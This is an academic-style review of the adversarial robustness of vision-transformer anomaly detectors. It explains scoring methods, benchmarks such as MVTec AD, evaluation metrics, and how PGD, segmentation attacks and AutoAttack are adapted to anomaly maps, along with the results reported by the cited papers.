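# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers for anomaly detection and pixel-level localisation

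## How vision transformers find and locate anomalies

Visual anomaly detection means deciding whether an image shows something abnormal, such as a scratch on a metal nut or a tumour in a brain scan. Anomaly localisation also marks the abnormal pixels. Industrial inspection is the main application, with medical imaging a distant second. The most accurate detectors today are vision transformers, neural networks that cut an image into small squares and relate every square to every other. Adversarial robustness is how well such a detector keeps giving the right answer when somebody deliberately alters its input, usually by an amount too small to notice. Where a detector is vulnerable depends on how it turns an image into an answer.

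### Learning from normal images alone

Defects are rare, and nobody can list all their possible forms in advance, so most detectors train only on normal images. This is called the one-class setting. Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and Thiran (2022), in *Anomaly Detection and Localization Using Attention-Guided Synthetic Anomaly and Test-Time Adaptation*, describe the aim as learning the distribution of normal samples and defining a score that labels samples outside it.

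The "one class" consists of normal images, which may cover many products. *FATE* (Wang, 2026) trains a separate model for each product category, while *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model on all of a dataset's categories. Neither uses images of real defects before testing.

For an image x, a model f produces an anomaly score and an anomaly map. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for defending detectors against attack, denotes these S(x; f) and M(x; f). S is a single number for the whole image, and the system flags the image if S exceeds a threshold. M is a grid of numbers in which a higher value means a more suspicious pixel. Many detectors compute S by averaging the highest values in M, so disturbing the map is likely to disturb the score too.

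### One image through a transformer

Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and a small vision transformer with 14-pixel patches, the combination that PatchGuard uses. The network cuts the image into 16 rows of 16 squares, 256 image patches in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A linear layer turns these into a vector of fixed length, 384 numbers in the small model, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is a token. (Many models carry one extra token that stands for the whole image. It plays no part in the map and can stay out of the picture here.)

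The 256 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the small and medium-sized versions. The central operation of each layer is attention. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, each of them again a vector. Stack these into matrices Q, K and V with one row per token, and the output of the attention step is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

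where d is the length of a query or key. Row i of the product QKᵀ contains the dot product of token i's query with each of the 256 keys, and a large value means a good match. Division by √d stops these values from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then exponentiates each value in the row and divides by the sum of the row, which leaves 256 positive weights that add up to one. With only three tokens and match values of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new version of token i is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. If a token spread its attention perfectly evenly over the image, every weight would be 1/256, or about 0.4%. At the other extreme nearly all the weight sits on one token, often the token itself.

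A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and joins their results. It then adds the joined result to the old tokens and passes each token separately through a small network called a multi-layer perceptron. The output is again 256 tokens. Each is still tied to its place in the image, which makes localisation possible, but now also contains information from the rest of the image. This mixing helps detect defects that can be recognised only from their surroundings, but it also allows a change in one corner of the image to affect the tokens in the opposite corner.

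Some layers are more useful than others for finding small defects. Wang compared successive layers of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learned general-purpose image features without labels. In the 24-layer version, the similarity between neighbouring layers drops sharply at four points, two of them near the end. The layers after these late drops keep the general context but lose local detail, so a scratch barely shows up in their output. Designers tend to use the middle layers instead. Guo and colleagues, for example, use the middle eight of twelve.

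### From tokens to an anomaly map

The most direct way to get an anomaly map is to train a head, a small network on top of the transformer that gives each token a score. In PatchGuard, the head is one more attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron whose weights are shared across all tokens. It produces a 16 × 16 grid of scores, which the system enlarges to the size of the image. The anomaly score is the mean of the five highest values in the grid. Training such a head requires both normal and anomalous examples, but the one-class setting provides only normal ones, so researchers usually add pseudo-anomalies, artificial defects made by distorting part of a normal image. In 2022, Bozorgtabar and colleagues trained on pseudo-anomalies with a simpler head, which uses learned weights to average the last layer's attention maps into a single map of the defect.

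A memory bank needs no training at all. Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, in *AnomalyDINO*, run a handful of normal reference images through an unmodified DINOv2 and store every token that comes out. The collection of stored tokens is the memory bank 𝓜. For each token p of a test image they then look up the nearest stored token:

$$d_{NN}(p;\mathcal{M})=\min_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}\in\mathcal{M}} d(p,p_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad d(x,y)=1-\frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

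The distance d is the cosine distance. It is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they stand at right angles. A patch of clean metal will have a close relative somewhere in the bank, and a patch with a scratch probably will not. The distances, enlarged to the full resolution and smoothed, form the anomaly map. For the anomaly score the method averages the highest 1% of them:

$$s(x)=\mathrm{mean}\big(\text{top }1\%\text{ of }\{d_{NN}(p_1;\mathcal{M}),\dots,d_{NN}(p_n;\mathcal{M})\}\big)$$

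The choice of 1% is a compromise, because the score should reflect the strongest evidence in the image but a single odd patch should not determine it, especially when the bank is small. Damm and colleagues use images whose shorter side is 448 or 672 pixels by default. A square image of 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches, so about ten determine the score. At 224 pixels, only two or three would.

Memory banks grow quickly. In one experiment, *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) builds a bank of 133,376 vectors from 521 normal images at 256 tokens each. Memory banks were used before transformers were applied to this task. PatchCore, a well-known detector from 2021, builds one from the features of a convolutional network, the standard type of image network before transformers. Plain distances work so well largely because the features are good. According to *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly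 Detectors*, the amount of anomaly in an image correlates directly with the difference in the features that large pre-trained networks compute.

Many of the strongest detectors instead rely on reconstruction. A network learns to rebuild normal images, or their features, and any part it rebuilds badly is treated as suspicious. Mishra, Verk and colleagues (2021) trained an early transformer of this type, *VT-ADL*, on normal images. A decoder rebuilt the image from the tokens, and a mixture of 150 Gaussian distributions modelled normal tokens, so that an unlikely token marked an anomalous location. The patches were 64 pixels wide on 512 × 512 images, so the anomaly map had to be drawn from a grid of only 8 × 8 values.

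Guo and colleagues' detector, Dinomaly2, reconstructs DINOv2 features instead of pixels and scores each token's anomaly by the cosine distance between its original and reconstructed features. A decoder that is too capable can reconstruct the defects too, so the method misses them. Ordinary softmax attention makes this easier because a token can put its weight on its own position and copy the feature there. Dinomaly2's decoder therefore uses a simpler form of attention that spreads its weight over the whole image.

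### The benchmarks

Five datasets recur in the work on attacks, four of them from industry. The table gives the training and test split that Guo and colleagues use.

| Dataset | Contents | Training images | Test images (normal / anomalous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 15 categories: 10 objects, 5 textures | 3,629 | 467 / 1,258 |
| VisA | 12 categories, among them circuit boards and scenes with several items | 8,659 | 962 / 1,200 |
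| BTAD | 3 industrial products with body and surface defects | 1,799 | 451 / 290 |
| MPDD | 6 kinds of metal part | 888 | 176 / 282 |

MVTec AD is the standard benchmark in the field. It includes objects such as bottles, screws, pills and zippers, and textures such as leather, wood and carpet. Annotators have outlined each defect to the pixel. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) notes that the images measure between 700 × 700 and 1024 × 1024 pixels. Shrinking them to 224 × 224 for a network therefore removes much of the detail.

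Mishra and colleagues published BTAD together with VT-ADL and reported 2,830 images, but the split in the table adds up to 2,540. Different papers may therefore not have used exactly the same BTAD images. BTAD's training set also contains a few anomalous samples, which slightly violates the one-class setting.

BraTS2021, the medical dataset in the group, consists of 1,251 magnetic resonance scans of the brain in which experts have marked the tumours. Each case comes in several imaging modes, and Nafez and colleagues use only FLAIR, in which tumour regions show up clearly.

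*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to MVTec AD in March 2025. The team built it because the leading models on the older benchmarks had come within a percentage point of one another. It has more than 8,000 images in eight categories: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Several of these are transparent, reflective or piled on top of each other, and some defects are extremely small. MVTec, the company behind both datasets, keeps the answers for part of the test images on its own server, where researchers submit their maps for scoring. One hidden test set has the same lighting as the training images, and another shows the same scenes under a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting.

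### Measuring detection and localisation

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal images wrongly flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it is the chance that a random anomalous image scores above a random normal one. If four normal images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three defective ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the defective image scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or 91.7%. Guessing gives 50%, and 0% means that every normal image scores above every defective one.

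Pixel AUROC applies the same calculation to the pixels of the anomaly map, but it can overstate how well the map locates defects. Damm and colleagues advise against relying on it alone, because 97.26% of the pixels in MVTec AD and 99.45% of those in VisA are normal. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, 1,000 of them defective, and the map ranks every defective pixel above 97% of the normal ones and below the other 3%. The pixel AUROC is 97%, but any threshold low enough to catch the whole defect also marks 2,970 normal pixels (3% of 99,000), so about three in four marked pixels are false positives.

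Real detectors show the same gap. On VisA, the largest version of Dinomaly2 has a pixel AUROC of 99.2% but an average precision of 54.7%. Average precision is the share of marked pixels that are defective, averaged as the threshold falls and more of the defect is marked. On MVTec AD, the two figures are 98.6% and 70.3%. Nafez and colleagues report localisation under attack as pixel AUROC, which is a reason to read those results with some caution.

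Per-region overlap (PRO) corrects a different fault, that large defects outweigh small ones when pixels are counted. Suppose an image has one defect of 900 pixels and another of 100, and at some threshold the map covers 810 pixels of the large one and 10 of the small one. The map covers 82% of the defective pixels, but its average coverage per defect is 50%, because it covers 90% of one defect and 10% of the other. Evaluators lower the threshold step by step, plot this average against the share of normal pixels wrongly marked as defective, and take the area under the curve up to a limit on that share, usually 30%. Papers call the result PRO, AUPRO or AU-PRO.

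The choice of limit greatly affects PRO. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a leading reconstruction detector on MVTec AD 2. From the same anomaly maps, they obtained a pixel AUROC of 88.0%, a PRO of 54.9% with the usual limit, and a PRO of 26.7% with a stricter limit of 5%.

### Where clean performance stands

Detection scores on unmodified images from the older benchmarks are close to their maximum. Dinomaly2 reaches an image AUROC of 99.9% on MVTec AD and 99.3% on VisA with one model per dataset, and Wang reports 99.75% and 99.42% with one model per category. AnomalyDINO reaches 96.6% on MVTec AD even when its memory bank is built from one normal image per category and rotated copies of it, but only 87.4% on VisA, where the scenes are more complicated. Localisation on MVTec AD has also improved, from a PRO of 80.7% for VT-ADL in 2021 (89.7% with noise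 added to its tokens) to 95.1% for the largest Dinomaly2.

Scores are much lower on MVTec AD 2. The detector that Liang and Osorio Rivera tested has an image AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD but 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, not far above guessing. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) does better at localisation, using a memory bank on DINOv3, the next generation of DINOv2. It reaches a pixel F1 of 57.4% on the hidden test images with familiar lighting, against 53.8% for the best entry in the previous year's competition. F1 combines the share of marked pixels that are actually defective with the share of defective pixels that are marked, and it is low if either is low. The 57.4% is an average of widely different results, such as 88.5% on fabric and 11.6% on cans, where some scratches are hard even for people to see.

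So these detectors can fairly be called near-perfect on two ageing benchmarks, but not in industrial inspection generally. The same caution applies to the work on attacks, because Nafez and colleagues tested on eight datasets but not on MVTec AD 2.

### Adversarial examples and natural shifts

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit on the size of the change, to push a model's output as far as possible in the wrong direction. To fool an anomaly detector, the attacker tries to raise the anomaly score of a normal image or lower that of a defective one.

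Detectors also make mistakes without an attack, because normal products start to look unfamiliar when a lamp ages or a lens drifts out of focus. *ShiftSplit-AD* imitates such shifts by changing brightness and contrast and adding blur and random noise. In one set of tests, it applies these changes only to the normal images to isolate the false alarms they cause. The damage from unfamiliar lighting can be modest. The F1 of Roming and colleagues' method falls from 57.4% on the hidden test set with familiar lighting to 54.4% on the one with mixed lighting. Their preparation included multiplying the brightness of the training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2.

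That remedy suits lighting because lighting varies in only a few ways, and a designer can prepare for most of them. An attacker has far more options, because a 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 colour values and the attacker may shift each one separately, typically by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Lighting changes do not depend on whether the product is defective, so at worst they tend to blur the scores of normal and defective images together and pull the AUROC towards 50%. An attacker who knows which images are defective can lower their scores and raise those of normal images, driving the AUROC well below 50%. Random noise of the same strength rarely produces a harmful combination of changes, but the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes one from the detector's gradients.

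## What counts as an attack on a score or on a map

A robustness figure depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. Most tests of anomaly detectors assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, give their attacker the transformer, the scoring function and the correct answer for each test image, including the outline of any defect. Few real attackers would have all of this, but evaluators grant it because a detector that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the scores.

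The attacker may change every colour value of the digital image within the budget, as long as the result is still a valid image. The attacker therefore needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. An adversarial patch, which is a sticker on the product itself, needs a limit on its area instead of on the size of each change. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) also requires the change to be imperceptible, so that a normal image stays normal and a defective one stays defective. A budget of 8 steps out of 255 satisfies this for most defects but perhaps not for the faintest. If a stain differs from its surroundings by 8 steps or fewer, the attacker can erase it completely, and a detector that then finds nothing has arguably made no mistake.

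Someone shipping faulty parts wants the detector to miss defects, while a saboteur trying to halt a production line wants false alarms. Early work on autoencoders, which Cao and colleagues review, first attacked only anomalous images and later both normal and anomalous ones. Attacking both is now the norm, and it is a harsher test because it can lower a detector's AUROC more than an attacker with only one of these goals would.

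### The PGD update

PGD approaches the attacker's goal in many small steps. It starts from the original image x₀, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+y\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t;f))\big),\qquad y=\begin{cases}+1&\text{normal image}\\-1&\text{anomalous image}\end{cases}$$

The gradient ∇S gives the rate at which the anomaly score rises as each colour value rises. The sign function discards the size of these rates, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The score rises when y = +1 and falls when y = −1. The projection Π then brings any value outside the permitted range back into it. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the step is 2/255. A colour value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If its gradient remains positive in a normal image, it rises to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, where it stays. A value of 252 can rise only to 255,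 the maximum colour value.

Such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up. If a score is linear in the image and its derivative has the same size g for each of the 150,528 colour values, changing every value by ε so that all the effects push the score the same way moves it by 150,528 × εg. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only √150,528 ≈ 388 times εg. The deliberate change is 388 times as effective as random noise of the same strength. This is a rough guide at best because real detectors are not linear, which is also why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

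The sign of the gradient suits a budget that limits each colour value separately. When the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, Cao and colleagues divide the gradient by its length and step in that direction. The projection then shrinks any change that exceeds the limit.

An anomaly map has many outputs, and the attacker has to combine them into one number before taking a gradient. Nafez and colleagues assign Y = +1 to every normal pixel and Y = −1 to every anomalous one, and aim to raise the map at the normal pixels and lower it at the anomalous ones. One way to write this is

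$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\sum_{i,j}Y_{ij}\,M_{ij}(x_t;f)\Big)\Big)$$

The paper's formula puts Y outside the gradient, next to α. Taken literally, that would reverse the change to the input pixels on the defect. This differs from putting Y inside the gradient, because attention lets any input pixel affect any token.

A plain sum also gives large regions more influence. If 246 patches are normal and 10 defective, the attack can make most of its gains on the normal ones and leave the defect visible. Khan and Krawczyk avoid this by averaging the two groups separately:

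$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|I_0|}\sum_{j\in I_0}a_j-\frac{1}{|I_1|}\sum_{j\in I_1}a_j$$

Here a_j is the score of patch j, I₀ is the set of normal patches, and I₁ is the set of defective ones. Each defective patch now has 24.6 times the weight of a normal one.

At least one attack on localisation came before the work that Nafez and colleagues present as the first to raise the issue of robustness in localisation. In *OmniAL*, Zhao (2023) ran five-step PGD on MVTec AD against three detectors, including Zhao's own convolutional one. One version of the attack increased the training loss, and another pushed the output towards a mask with normal and defective areas swapped. At 8/255, the swapped mask did more damage to DRAEM, an older detector trained on pseudo-anomalies, whose pixel AUROC fell to 43.6%, against 48.7% with the training loss. It did less damage to Zhao's own detector (85.1% against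 80.2%). Five steps make a weak attack, so these results show mainly that the choice of objective matters.

### Comparing budgets

The same budget can be generous in one norm and tiny in another. If each of n colour values may change by ε, the Euclidean length of the whole change can reach

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

For a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every colour value by ε = 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 388 × 0.0314, or about 12.2. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 is about 24 times smaller. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each colour value by a third of one step out of 255, and rounding to whole numbers would remove the change when the image was saved. The attacker could instead change about 16,000 values, 11% of the total, by one full step each.

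A Euclidean budget does not have to be spread evenly, though. An attack that concentrates a length of 0.5 on a single image patch of 588 values can change each value by more than 5 steps. The conversion therefore compares only the longest changes the two budgets allow, and does not prove that one attack is 24 times weaker than the other.

This matters for the robustness results in both norms. Nafez and colleagues test Euclidean budgets from 16/255 to 128/255. Their main budget of 8/255 per value allows a change about 24 times as long as even the largest of these. Khan and Krawczyk use a Euclidean budget of 64/255 on images of 448 × 448 pixels. Those images have four times as many colour values, so 8/255 per value allows a change of length 24.3, which is 97 times their Euclidean budget. Their defended detector loses little under the Euclidean attack, and they attribute this to the way a Euclidean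 limit spreads the change over all pixels. The small budget is a simpler explanation, because a Euclidean limit also allows concentrated changes, and this one would let a single colour value move by 64 steps.

### Ruining the map and hiding the defect

The best attack on an anomaly map is not necessarily the best attack on the image score, though papers often treat an attack on the map as an attack on the score too. Nafez and colleagues argue that the same attack should be best for both in PatchGuard, because its image score is the mean of the highest values in the map. A small example shows that this does not follow.

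In a hypothetical test set, half the images are normal and half are defective. Each image has 256 patches, 10 of which are defective in each defective image, and the image score is the mean of its five highest patch scores. Without an attack, the detector gives every normal patch 0.1 and every defective patch 0.9. The attacker can set any patch's score to any value from 0.1 to 0.9. Every attack raises all the patches of the normal images to 0.9, so the attacks differ only in how they change the defective images.

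| Attack on the defective image | Its normal patches | Its defective patches | Its image score | Score of the normal image | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both images clean | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Flip every patch | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 0% |
| Lower every patch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 24.5% |
| Lower the defect, raise the rest slightly | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

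Flipping every patch ruins the map completely, but the defective image still scores 0.9 because 246 normal patches now look defective. The normal image also scores 0.9, so detection falls to chance and no lower. If the factory's threshold is 0.5, the system marks the wrong places on the faulty part but still stops it, so the attack doesn't help someone who wants to ship the part.

Lowering every patch of the defective image gets the part through and reverses the ranking of the two images. The map of the defective image is now blank, which is less bad by pixel AUROC than a map that is exactly wrong. (The 24.5% comes from pooling the patches of both images. A defective patch ties with the 246 normal patches beside it and loses to the 256 in the normal image, so it earns half of 246 wins out of 502.)

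The last row shows that an attack can meet both goals at once. AUROC depends only on order, so the attacker can keep the defect's scores below those of its surroundings while keeping the whole image's score below those of normal images. This requires controlling how far each patch's score moves, whereas attacks usually push every score as far as possible. Something similar can happen by accident. The attack pushes all the patch scores in a normal image in the same direction, but in a defective image it has to raise some and lower others within the same budget. The scores of the defective image's normal patches may then rise less than those of the normal image, and the image AUROC would fall below 50%.

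The number of patches an attacker has to control also depends on the goal. Raising the scores of five patches in a normal image, about 2% of its area, is enough to cause a false alarm. Hiding the defect requires lowering the scores of all ten defective patches, since the mean of the top five stays high if any five of them keep their high scores. The attacker must also keep the scores of the other 246 patches from rising in their place.

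Nafez and colleagues also discuss an attack that lowers only the defect's scores, so that the map of a defective image looks like that of a normal one. In the example, this gives the same result as lowering every patch. They correctly call this attack far less effective against localisation and say that PatchGuard withstands it, though they give no figures at that point. Their attacks on rival detectors targeted detection and localisation together. This hardly matters for a detector that fails anyway, but one that survives a map-flipping attack could still have a lower detection score under an attack aimed only at the image score.

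### Attacks borrowed from segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image to a class, such as road or sky, and is similar enough to localisation for its attacks to carry over. Segmentation researchers found that pixels the model already misclassifies dominate the gradient that plain PGD follows, a problem that also affects anomaly maps. The usual loss for each pixel is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of that class, the raw output before softmax, is −(1 − p). A pixel that the model still gets right with p = 0.9 therefore contributes a gradient of size 0.1, while one that it already gets badly wrong with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99.

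Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into the pixels that the model still classifies correctly, P^T, and those it gets wrong, P^F:

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in P^T}L_j+\frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in P^F}L_k,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

H and W are the height and width of the image, and T is the number of steps. In the first step λ is 0, so only the correctly classified pixels count. At step 11 of a 20-step attack, they count three times as much as the misclassified ones, and by the last step the weights are nearly equal (0.525 and 0.475). Gu and colleagues explain that ignoring the misclassified pixels throughout would not work, because some of them would become correct again once the attack stopped targeting them.

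Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, combine three attacks into an ensemble called SEA, each with its own way of weighting pixels:

- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, so badly misclassified pixels drop out gradually.
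- Masked cross-entropy gives misclassified pixels a weight of exactly zero. The cut-off is abrupt, and pixels can flip back and forth across it.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

The balanced version targets mean intersection over union (mIoU), a standard segmentation metric. To compute it, divideQthe number of correctly labelled pixels in each class by the number that either the model or the annotator assigned to that class, then average the results over classes. Because mIoU depends on the whole test set, an attacker cannot optimise it one image at a time. But a class's intersection over union cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, so lowering that share for each class forces mIoU down.

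Each of the three attacks runs for 300 steps. The first 90 use twice the permitted budget, the next 90 use one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 use the budget itself. Each later stage starts from the previous result, reduced to fit the new budget. This schedule helps the attack avoid getting stuck. SEA then keeps the worst outcome for each image, with a search over combinations of outcomes for mIoU. On a segmentation model with a small vision transformer, trained to resist attacks, pixel accuracy at 12/255 is 17.4% under SegPGD and 8.9% under SEA. At 4/255, it is 57.3% under SegPGD and 55.3% under SEA. A weaker attack can therefore overestimate robustness slightly at a small budget and severely at a larger one.

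Nafez and colleagues apply both methods to image patches instead of pixels. An anomaly map has two classes of extremely unequal size, so the balanced loss may be the most useful part of SEA here. Its class counts would have to come from pseudo-anomalies, however, because the real training images contain no defects. Both methods also require a definition of a "correct" patch. For a head that outputs probabilities, 0.5 is a natural threshold, but distances from a memory bank have no natural threshold. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) also found that segmentation models trained on SEA's attacks protect large objects better than small ones, which is a concern because most defects are small.

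Both methods flip the map, so they have the weakness described above when evaluators use them to test detection.

### AutoAttack with only two classes

AutoAttack is a standard test for image classifiers. Croce and Hein built it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) after finding that many defences looked strong only because their evaluators had chosen poor settings for PGD. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases robustness was lower than the papers had reported.

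Two of the ensemble's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when progress slows, returning each time to the best image found so far. With a fixed step, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so running 1,000 iterations, as in PGD-1000, does not guarantee a strong attack. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that needs no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

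One Auto-PGD version uses cross-entropy and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Cross-entropy can fail on a very confident classifier: when p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing a single decision. DLR is immune to such scaling:

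$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-c}{m_1-m_3}$$

Here c is the logit of the correct class, w is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and m₁ and m₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if the logits are 500, 300 and 100. The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Across 43 classifiers, average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR, while under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy it was 54.8%.

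An anomaly detector has only two classes, normal and anomalous, so there is no third logit for the DLR loss to use. Using the second in its place would make the loss's numerator and denominator equal in size, so the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image, with a gradient of zero. AutoAttack's standard configuration runs a targeted form of DLR that also includes the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

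Nafez and colleagues replace the DLR component with ordinary PGD and keep the others. This is a reasonable test, but it lacks the part that Croce and Hein designed for overconfident models. Attacking the raw anomaly score, before any function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, may partly compensate. PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so the scale of the score does not matter as long as the derivatives do not round to zero.

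### Scores without a usable gradient

All the gradient attacks rely on the score changing smoothly with small changes in the image. A memory bank breaks this assumption because it scores each token by its distance to the nearest stored token. This distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but the gradient changes abruptly when a different stored token becomes the nearest. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of a token that lies between two stored tokens, A and B, and slightly closer to A. Moving the token away from A brings it closer to B. Once B is the nearest, the next step moves the token back towards A.

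Khan and Krawczyk judge this signal too noisy for PGD, so they train a small network, the DistanceProbe, to predict the distance smoothly from the token, and use its gradient instead. The direct gradient may be more useful than they suggest, since Nafez and colleagues report that PGD almost completely reverses the output of PatchCore, which also uses nearest neighbours. Still, the probe's smoother gradient gives the attacker a more consistent direction. The real detector has to score the resulting images, and if the attack fails there, either the detector is robust or the probe approximated the distance poorly.

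Khan and Krawczyk leave out AutoAttack for the same reason. It expects differentiable logits, and they argue that with the DistanceProbe in place of those logits, it would add nothing to the PGD attacks they already run. That argument does not cover Square Attack, which could query the real nearest-neighbour score directly. Square Attack would be a useful check because its success would not depend on how well the DistanceProbe imitates the detector.

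## How detectors without a defence fail

Nafez and colleagues attacked ten existing undefended detectors using PGD-1000 with a budget of 8/255. They used eight datasets: the five described earlier, plus WFDD (woven fabrics), DTD-Synthetic (artificial textures) and Head-CT (200 scan slices, half showing a haemorrhage). The table gives average AUROC, in per cent, over all eight datasets for eight of the detectors.

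| Detector | Method | Detection, clean | Detection, attacked | Localisation, clean | Localisation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralAD | Transformer, learns to spot distorted features | 95.5 | 12.6 | 97.0 | 12.6 |
| MuSc | Transformer, compares test images with one another | not reported | not reported | 92.0 | 5.5 |
| PatchCore | Convolutional, memory bank | 91.0 | 4.2 | 95.7 | 4.3 |
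| SimpleNet | Convolutional, learns to spot distorted features | 93.8 | 4.0 | 95.9 | 4.5 |
| ReContrast | Convolutional, reconstructs features | 93.9 | 4.3 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| DRAEM | Convolutional, trains on pseudo-anomalies | 86.7 | 4.6 | 91.0 | 5.6 |
| GLASS | Convolutional, pseudo-anomalies in images and features | 98.1 | 7.4 | 97.2 | 7.1 |
| GLAD | Diffusion model, reconstructs images | 97.2 | 10.8 | 97.2 | 13.6 |

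Every detector did badly under attack on every dataset, not just on average. The best result on any single dataset was 16.3% for detection and 18.3% for localisation, both from GeneralAD. GeneralAD's results are a little better than those of the convolutional detectors, but they are weak evidence that transformers resist attack. MuSc, which also normally runs on a vision transformer, did worse at localisation than three of the convolutional detectors, and GLAD did about as well as GeneralAD.

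The strength of the attack makes a large difference. On MVTec AD, this 1,000-step attack reduced DRAEM's pixel AUROC to 3.9%, while Zhao's five-step attack at the same budget left it at 43.6%. The attacks also had different objectives, but the number of steps probably explains much of the gap.

Cao and colleagues used a smaller budget of 2/255 to attack five detectors (OCR-GAN, SPADE, CFlow, FastFlow and CFA) on the toothbrush category of MVTec AD. The detectors had clean AUROCs of 85.3% to 100%, and the attack reduced all five to 0%. The category has just 12 normal and 30 defective test images, which make 360 normal-defective pairs, and CFA went from ranking every pair correctly to ranking every pair wrongly. The test covered only image scores in this one small category, so it doesn't show how the attack affects anomaly maps.

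### Worse than guessing

At 4.2%, PatchCore scores the defective image above the normal one in only about one pair out of 24. A detector near 0% still has the information that separates defective images from normal ones but ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, whereas a detector at 50% has lost that information. The factory cannot fix this by reversing the detector's decisions, because it does not know which images have been attacked and would get the unattacked ones wrong.

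Even an AUROC near zero does not determine how many faulty parts would get through, because that also depends on the threshold. Suppose a factory stops every part that scores above 0.5. If the attack brings normal images to 0.45 and defective ones to 0.40, the AUROC is 0% and every faulty part passes. If it brings them to 0.60 and 0.55, the AUROC is still 0%, but the factory stops every part. Neither Nafez and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues give error rates at a fixed threshold in these comparisons, so it is unclear how often the detectors would pass faulty parts or stop good ones.

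### Earlier evidence from a related task

Transformers had already failed in a similar way on out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether an image is of a kind the model learned from. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection of small photographs and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. The attack took 30 small steps along the sign of the gradient to make 128 unfamiliar images look familiar.

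One of the models was CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image and its matching text similar vectors. Here, its score compares how well an image matches the names of the familiar categories with how well it matches the names of the unfamiliar ones. When Fort changed the unfamiliar images by 1/255, CLIP's AUROC fell from 94.68% to below 10%. Fort left the familiar images unaltered, whereas Nafez and colleagues altered both kinds and allowed changes eight times as large.

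A large vision transformer did somewhat better, and how much better depended on how Fort turned its features into a score. The standard choice was the Mahalanobis distance. For an image with feature vector z, it is the smallest value over all familiar classes k of

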